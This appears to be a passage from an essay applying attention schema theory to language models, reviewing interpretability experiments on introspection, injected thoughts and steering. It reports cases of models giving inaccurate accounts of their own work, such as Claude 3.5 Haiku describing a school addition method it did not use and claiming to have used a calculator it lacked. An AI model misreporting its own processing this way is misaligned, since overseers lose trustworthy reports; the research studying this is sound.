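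The contents of the J-space are harder to reconcile with a spotlight. A spotlight lands on something that is already there, such as a word or a face, but "spider" was in the J-space without appearing in the prompt. In the example of the two contracts, the J-space might contain "payment", "deadline" and "penalty" without showing which contract each belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens lists concepts but does not reveal how the model connects them. Saying that the spotlight is on the second contract would therefore claim more than anyone can currently read from the J-space, and it would be safer to describe the focus as a topic than as an object.

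Even with these errors, the spotlight model fits the J-space much better than it fits the attention heads. When a list changes from animals to colours, "the model has moved on from animals to colours" is a fair summary of what happened in the workspace layers, but no equally simple summary is available for the heads.

### A focus without a model of it

None of this means that the model has a schema of its focus. Like the hamburger model in Graziano's example, "spider" in the J-space is information about a thing, not about attention to that thing. Researchers can use it to see what the model has selected, but the model needs further information to represent the selection itself. Without that information, the J-space could be like blood flow in the brain, which the brain doesn't model.

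Dehaene and Naccache similarly distinguish making information globally available from self-monitoring, a system's ability to obtain information about its own processing. They connect self-monitoring with Graziano's idea of a schematic model of attention. They think the J-space clearly provides global availability but shows only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also note that the J-space already exists after the first stage of training, when the model has learned only to predict text and doesn't seem to monitor itself. If they are right, a network can have a workspace well before it has any model of that workspace.

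Gurnee and colleagues see some hints of an attention schema. They reason that if the theory applies to language models, the J-space should contain a description of the model's activity as well as the things it is working on. Words such as "thinking" and "focused" sometimes appear next to the concept the model is concentrating on, though the researchers say this is not the norm. A word like "focused" could be part of a schema, or it could be there because the prompt told the model to concentrate.

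The word lists could also be used to test for a schema. At the first colour after a run of animals, a network with a schema should represent not only colours but also the fact that its focus has just moved, and perhaps that another animal could move it back. That information should change if researchers move the focus directly without changing the list. Gurnee and colleagues measured how quickly the colours replaced the animals, but did not test whether anything in the model represented the change.

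## Do a language model's human-style self-descriptions follow its own processing?

Even if a language model has a main focus, its statements about its attention may be unrelated to it. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model's self-descriptions change when its processing changes. A self-description might follow the content the model is working on, such as a list of colours; the act of attending, including moments when the focus moves or slips; or the routing of information, meaning which attention heads draw on which tokens. Most experiments have tested content, and by Graziano's standard a description of content is not yet a model of attention.

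### Adding one way and describing another

The closest documented mismatch comes from arithmetic. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activity down into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9, and mapped how the features affect one another. They found two routes working in parallel:

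- A rough route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- An exact route finds the last digit. Features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activate a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

Neither route is enough alone, but the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives that answer.

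When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. They checked that the model had used the same two routes in this conversation. In their account, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened the two routes because they produce correct sums, and it strengthened the explanation because people write such explanations.

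A model's statement that it is turning its attention to the second contract could have the same origin. The statement would be a good description of how people read contracts, but the model could compare the contracts well even if the statement didn't describe what its attention heads were doing.

The school method and the circuit both deal with the last digits separately, but any two ways of adding the same numbers are likely to have something in common. To be a caricature of the circuit, the explanation would also have to change when the circuit changed. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model fill in the year of a journal citation, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. A similar replacement during a sum could show whether the explanation changes as well.

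The case is also limited evidence about attention, because the model explained itself in words after the event, whereas a system uses an attention schema while it is attending. A network could have a useful schema and still describe its attention wrongly when asked.

Later work suggests why a model might accurately report the result of an addition but not the method. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude models the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space, followed by the answer, 49. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. If its reports draw on the J-space, it can report 21 accurately, but its account of the addition must come from somewhere else. Similarly, a model might accurately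 report that it is working on the second contract while having no information about how its heads selected it.

Some of a language model's self-descriptions match its processing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, its written working matched the computation Anthropic researchers found inside the model. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none.

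A language model's statements of ignorance seem to follow its processing only roughly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated features for known answers, the model named a sport for a person it knew nothing about. Its usual admission of ignorance therefore depends on an internal state, but that state seems closer to familiarity with the name than to knowledge of the answer. The model sometimes answers wrongly when it recognizes a name, for example by crediting a well-known AI researcher with a paper by other people. Attention schema theory would allow a crude self-description like this, which is inaccurate but still changes with something in the network, although this one describes knowledge rather than attention.

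### Reporting an implanted thought

A conversation cannot show whether a model is describing its internal state or making up a plausible story. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by putting a known concept into a model's activity. Lindsey recorded the model's activity for a concept, such as loudness, and subtracted its typical activity for other concepts. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The strongest model detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials.

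Lindsey also put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually answered no, but it was more likely to answer yes if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. The visible text was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that a self-report can depend on an internal state.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found evidence against the objection that any disturbance simply makes a model more likely to say yes. Models detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when nothing had been injected. Detection also depended on many parts of the network instead of a single direction that pushes toward "yes". Much of the computation happens in the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, not in the attention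 heads. Detection improved by about 50 percent when the researchers removed directions associated with refusing requests, and by about 75 percent when they used a vector trained to improve it. Models may therefore have more information about their internal states than they usually report.

According to Macar, base models, which have learned only to predict text, lack this ability, and it emerges in later training. This matters for a spotlight model learned from text, because base models have already read an enormous number of descriptions of thoughts and distractions, and this did not lead them to report disturbances in their own activity. However, some of the gap could arise because base models are also worse at answering direct questions.

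Noticing a disturbance and identifying it are separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably say what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model could identify an injected thought, without testing whether it could detect one. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought, and began its reply with a claim to have detected one. With nothing injected, the most likely word for the thought was "elephant". When they injected "lightning" while the model was reading the prompt, it named lightning instead, and in tests with 100 concepts it named the injected one in most trials. "Lightning" did not become likely earlier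 in the reply, so the injection did more than raise the word's probability throughout.

Even the false report of an elephant had an internal source, because "elephant" was already prominent in the J-space while the model was reading the prompt. The model seems to answer by retrieving whichever concept is most available, whether or not anyone implanted it. This would explain how it can identify a concept correctly but be wrong about where it came from.

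A further experiment confirmed that such reports depend on the J-space. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the part of the item's representation inside the J-space, which held only 6 or 7 percent of the variance, for the same part of another item's representation. This put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5 percent, and that small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the new item from entering the J-space.

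The injection experiments show that models can track content and sometimes detect a disturbance in it. In Graziano's broad sense of attention, an injected concept that gains influence over later processing has some of the model's attention, so noticing it is a little like noticing a distraction. But a model could detect an unusual pattern of activity without representing how much influence that pattern has. None of these experiments changed where the attention heads read from, so they don't test whether the model's reports follow that routing.

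*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) also argues that the idea of an injected thought, the names of the concepts and the form of the report all come from human descriptions of thinking. A model can use these descriptions to report an internal state correctly, just as a thermometer can be accurate on a scale that people designed. But the human wording makes the process behind the report look more human than the evidence warrants.

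### Told to think about citrus fruits

An attention schema should represent attending as well as the thing attended to. The most suggestive evidence that a language model does this comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the J-lens readout over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. The readout at other layers included "thinking", "imagine", "imagery" and "focused". None of these words was in the sentence the model was copying.

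Words about the mental activity tended to appear in earlier layers than words about its content. The researchers suggest that the model may first represent that it is performing a mental operation, and then the result. But the instruction could have produced "focused" by association, just as the mention of citrus fruits could have produced "orange".

The researchers tested this simpler explanation for the content. When the prompt did not mention the concept, it almost never appeared in the J-space. Mentioning it with no instruction to think about it was enough to make it appear on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. Priming by the words of the prompt therefore explains much of the result. Telling the model not to think about the concept did little to keep it out, but describing it as irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than a bare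 mention did. Priming alone would not predict that reduction, because both prompts named the concept, so the model does seem to have some control over what stays in its J-space.

These comparisons measured words for the target concept, not words such as "focused", so priming remains a good explanation for why the model seems to describe attending. A better test would keep the prompt fixed and weaken the representation of "orange" inside the model. If the model then wrote something like "distracted" instead of "focused", its choice of word would depend on the state of its attention. If it still wrote "focused", the word would probably depend on the instruction.

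Another experiment by the same researchers shows that an instruction can change the J-space without changing the processing it seems to describe. They gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. Words for Python became much more prominent in the J-space, but a measure of how the rest of the model's activity represented the code's language stayed close to its usual level. Instructions to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalisation style had similar effects. The instructions moved the second measure by about one standard deviation or less, while examples that really had the imagined property moved it by three to six.

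An instruction to focus might similarly add the idea of being focused to the J-space while the attention heads still draw on the same tokens. The J-space would then contain a self-description that was wrong about the routing but useful for answering questions about the task. It is unknown whether this happens with attention, because the researchers tested only properties of the text.

As with the character counts, a description of something the model is using may enter the J-space only when a question requires it. When the model predicted an adjective as the next word of one passage, "adjective" did not appear in the J-space, but it did appear when the researchers asked for the part of speech. A word such as "focused" might likewise appear only when a prompt makes concentration part of the task, whereas Graziano's schema is automatic. The best evidence for such a schema in a model would be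 a representation of distraction or a change of focus during ordinary work, in a prompt that doesn't mention attention.

The nearest example involves failed attempts to suppress a thought. Gurnee and colleagues told models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept often appeared in the J-space anyway, and so did "damn" and words related to failure. Across 40 concepts, "damn" and the failure words each appeared in more than 80 percent of trials in a model with assistant training and in 30 percent or fewer in its base model. Neither was common when the models were told to think about the concept.

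If these words appeared because the thought had intruded, they would be good evidence that the model tracks lapses in its own attention. The researchers do not claim this, since the instruction itself might have caused the words. Human writing often describes people who try not to think about something and fail, and the trained model may predict the same failure for the assistant character it produces. The next step would be to remove the unwanted concept from the J-space and see whether "damn" disappears too.

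Other evidence also suggests that models use the same representations for their own experiences and for other people's. When the researchers suppressed the J-space while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described its experience, its answers lost much of their experiential language. The same suppression also reduced experiential language in short stories about other characters, though the stories stayed coherent. The J-space therefore matters for describing a mind in human terms, but this experiment gives no reason to think that Claude's descriptions of itself are specifically about its own network.

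### Where a vision-language model looks

Only one of these lines of research deals directly with attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues mention a small set of heads that controls both where a vision-language model attends and its report of what it is looking at. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) describes such a set in Qwen3-VL-8B.

They used strips of six comic panels because it is easy to tell which panel a description refers to. They asked the model about each panel in turn and measured how much weight every head gave to every panel. If A(k, j) is a head's total weight on panel j when the question is about panel k, then

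gaze score = [A(1, 1) + A(2, 2) + … + A(6, 6)] / 6

A head scores high only if it gives a lot of weight to the panel in the question. A head that gives the picture little weight scores close to zero, even if that weight always goes to the right panel.

The researchers selected the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152. When the model described a strip from left to right, these heads drew mainly on the first panel until the text moved on, then shifted to the second within a few tokens, and so on to the sixth. A random 100 of the remaining heads showed no such pattern. A single moving spotlight describes the selected heads well for this task, but it leaves out the other 91 percent.

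Gandikota and Bau then forced the selected heads to use only one of the six panels, without changing the question. The model's answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1 percent of trials, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. Doing the same to random heads did not redirect the answer, and doing it to all the heads made the output meaningless.

This is strong evidence that routing determines what the model describes. But the result can be explained without any model of attention. The heads supply information about a panel, and the language model writes about that information. Similarly, turning a camera changes the picture on a connected screen, even though the camera doesn't represent which way it points. These tests scored descriptions of the panels, not statements about where the model was looking, although Gurnee and colleagues refer to what a model "self-reports looking at".

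One example suggests that a model's self-descriptions can differ from its processing. While the model was describing a strip, the researchers redirected the selected heads every 50 tokens, to panels 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 and 6 in turn. The descriptions followed the heads, but the model kept numbering them 1, 2, 3, as if it were reading from left to right. It reached number 9, although the strip had only six panels, and descriptions 7 and 8 were identical. If the numbers stood for panels, they followed the usual form of such a list rather than the model's attention. However, this is a single run, and the model may only have been counting its descriptions.

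It would be easy to redirect the heads and then ask the model which panel it was looking at. This would supply the half of the two-way test in which the routing changes and the text stays the same. A correct answer might not show that the model had detected the change in routing, because the heads may copy a panel's position along with its contents. The model could then infer the answer from that information, as people can tell which way they are facing from the view.

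### Wandering off topic and coming back

Normandale and colleagues go further than any of these experiments, writing that recent findings suggest the largest language models can monitor and adjust their attention during tasks. They cite *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to put their internal representations into words but doesn't test whether they can monitor and adjust their attention. Many of the same researchers, including Graziano, carried out a more relevant study.

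In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while continually adding an unrelated concept to the residual stream. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability better. The model restarted in 7.4 percent of nearly 5,000 replies, and its final attempt was better than its first in about half of those cases. The other models restarted much less often. Without the steering, none of 7,892 replies included a restart.

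The restarts give little evidence that the model monitors its attention, although they resemble those of someone who notices that their mind has wandered. The announcement of a mistake tracks the content of the reply. The researchers took the off-topic beginnings of such replies and gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer, without the interference. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for similar replies with the interference. Without the interference, the model had no internal disturbance to detect, so its off-topic text must have been enough to trigger the restarts.

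What happens after the restart is harder to explain, because the interference continues but the model mostly stays on topic. Recent on-topic text could help to keep it there. The researchers tested this by scoring how relevant the continuation was after different kinds of text, with the interference on throughout:

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without interference | 30.4 |
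| The model's own text up to and including its correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that resists the interference. The researchers found 26 features that seemed to contribute. Switching them off reduced restarts by 25 percent, but switching off random features did not. Resisting the unrelated concept counts as control of attention in Graziano's broad sense, because the concept competes with the question for influence over the reply. But control doesn't require a model of attention, and the features may respond to off-topic text or to phrases used in corrections.

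An instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed. Similarly, learning a spotlight model of attention from text could teach a language model to write as if it had noticed a lapse without making it better at correcting one.

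A 2026 study found a similar gap between knowledge and performance on the Stroop test. People taking the test have to name the colour of a word's ink, such as blue for the word "red" in blue ink, and the word's meaning interferes. Language models could explain the test without performing better on it. Their explanations show knowledge about attention in general, like textbook knowledge of blood flow, but don't show tracking of content, attending or routing. The result isn't evidence against an attention schema either, since people who understand the test still find the words distracting.

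### Training a model to explain itself

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to describe its own processing accurately, but researchers can train for accuracy directly. Pepper and colleagues did so without changing the language model itself. They took an internal vector, adjusted it and inserted it into a prompt that asked for its meaning. The simplest version of the adjustment was

adjusted vector = a × original vector + b

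where training sets the number a and the vector b. For training, the researchers used vectors whose meanings they already knew, at least approximately.

Without this help, the model gave fluent answers that often had no connection to the vector. One vector responded to computer code that waits for an event, such as a mouse click. The untrained method described it as a small hill, a notification or a formal meeting, depending on how strongly the vector was inserted. The trained method correctly described code for handling events at all three strengths. Across about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, training a more flexible adjustment raised the share of descriptions that matched the right held-out topic from about 1 percent to 94 percent.

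The method also worked on representations that the model had formed while answering a question. When asked for the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The trained method recovered the unstated link in 91 percent of 500 such questions, compared with 56 percent for the untrained method. Like the appearance of "spider" in the J-space, this result shows that content is being tracked. The model was not monitoring itself, because the researchers had to select the vectors and insert them into the prompt. Tools that read the same activity from outside found the link in 86 percent of the questions, so the model's own access gave it only a modest advantage.

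Other work comes closer to attention as influence. Pepper and colleagues report that Li and co-workers trained models to explain several aspects of their own computation, including how removing part of the input would affect the output. A model that could do this for two contracts could report which one mattered more to its answer. Li and co-workers found that models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, which suggests that the explanations use some information that a model can get more easily about itself than other models can.

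Even so, a model might predict the effect of removing a contract by computing how it would answer with only the other one, without any record of what influenced its original answer. That would make it good at predicting its own behaviour without giving it a continually updated model of its attention. Changing the routing while both contracts stay in the prompt, as in the two-way test, could distinguish this kind of prediction from one that relies on a model of attention.
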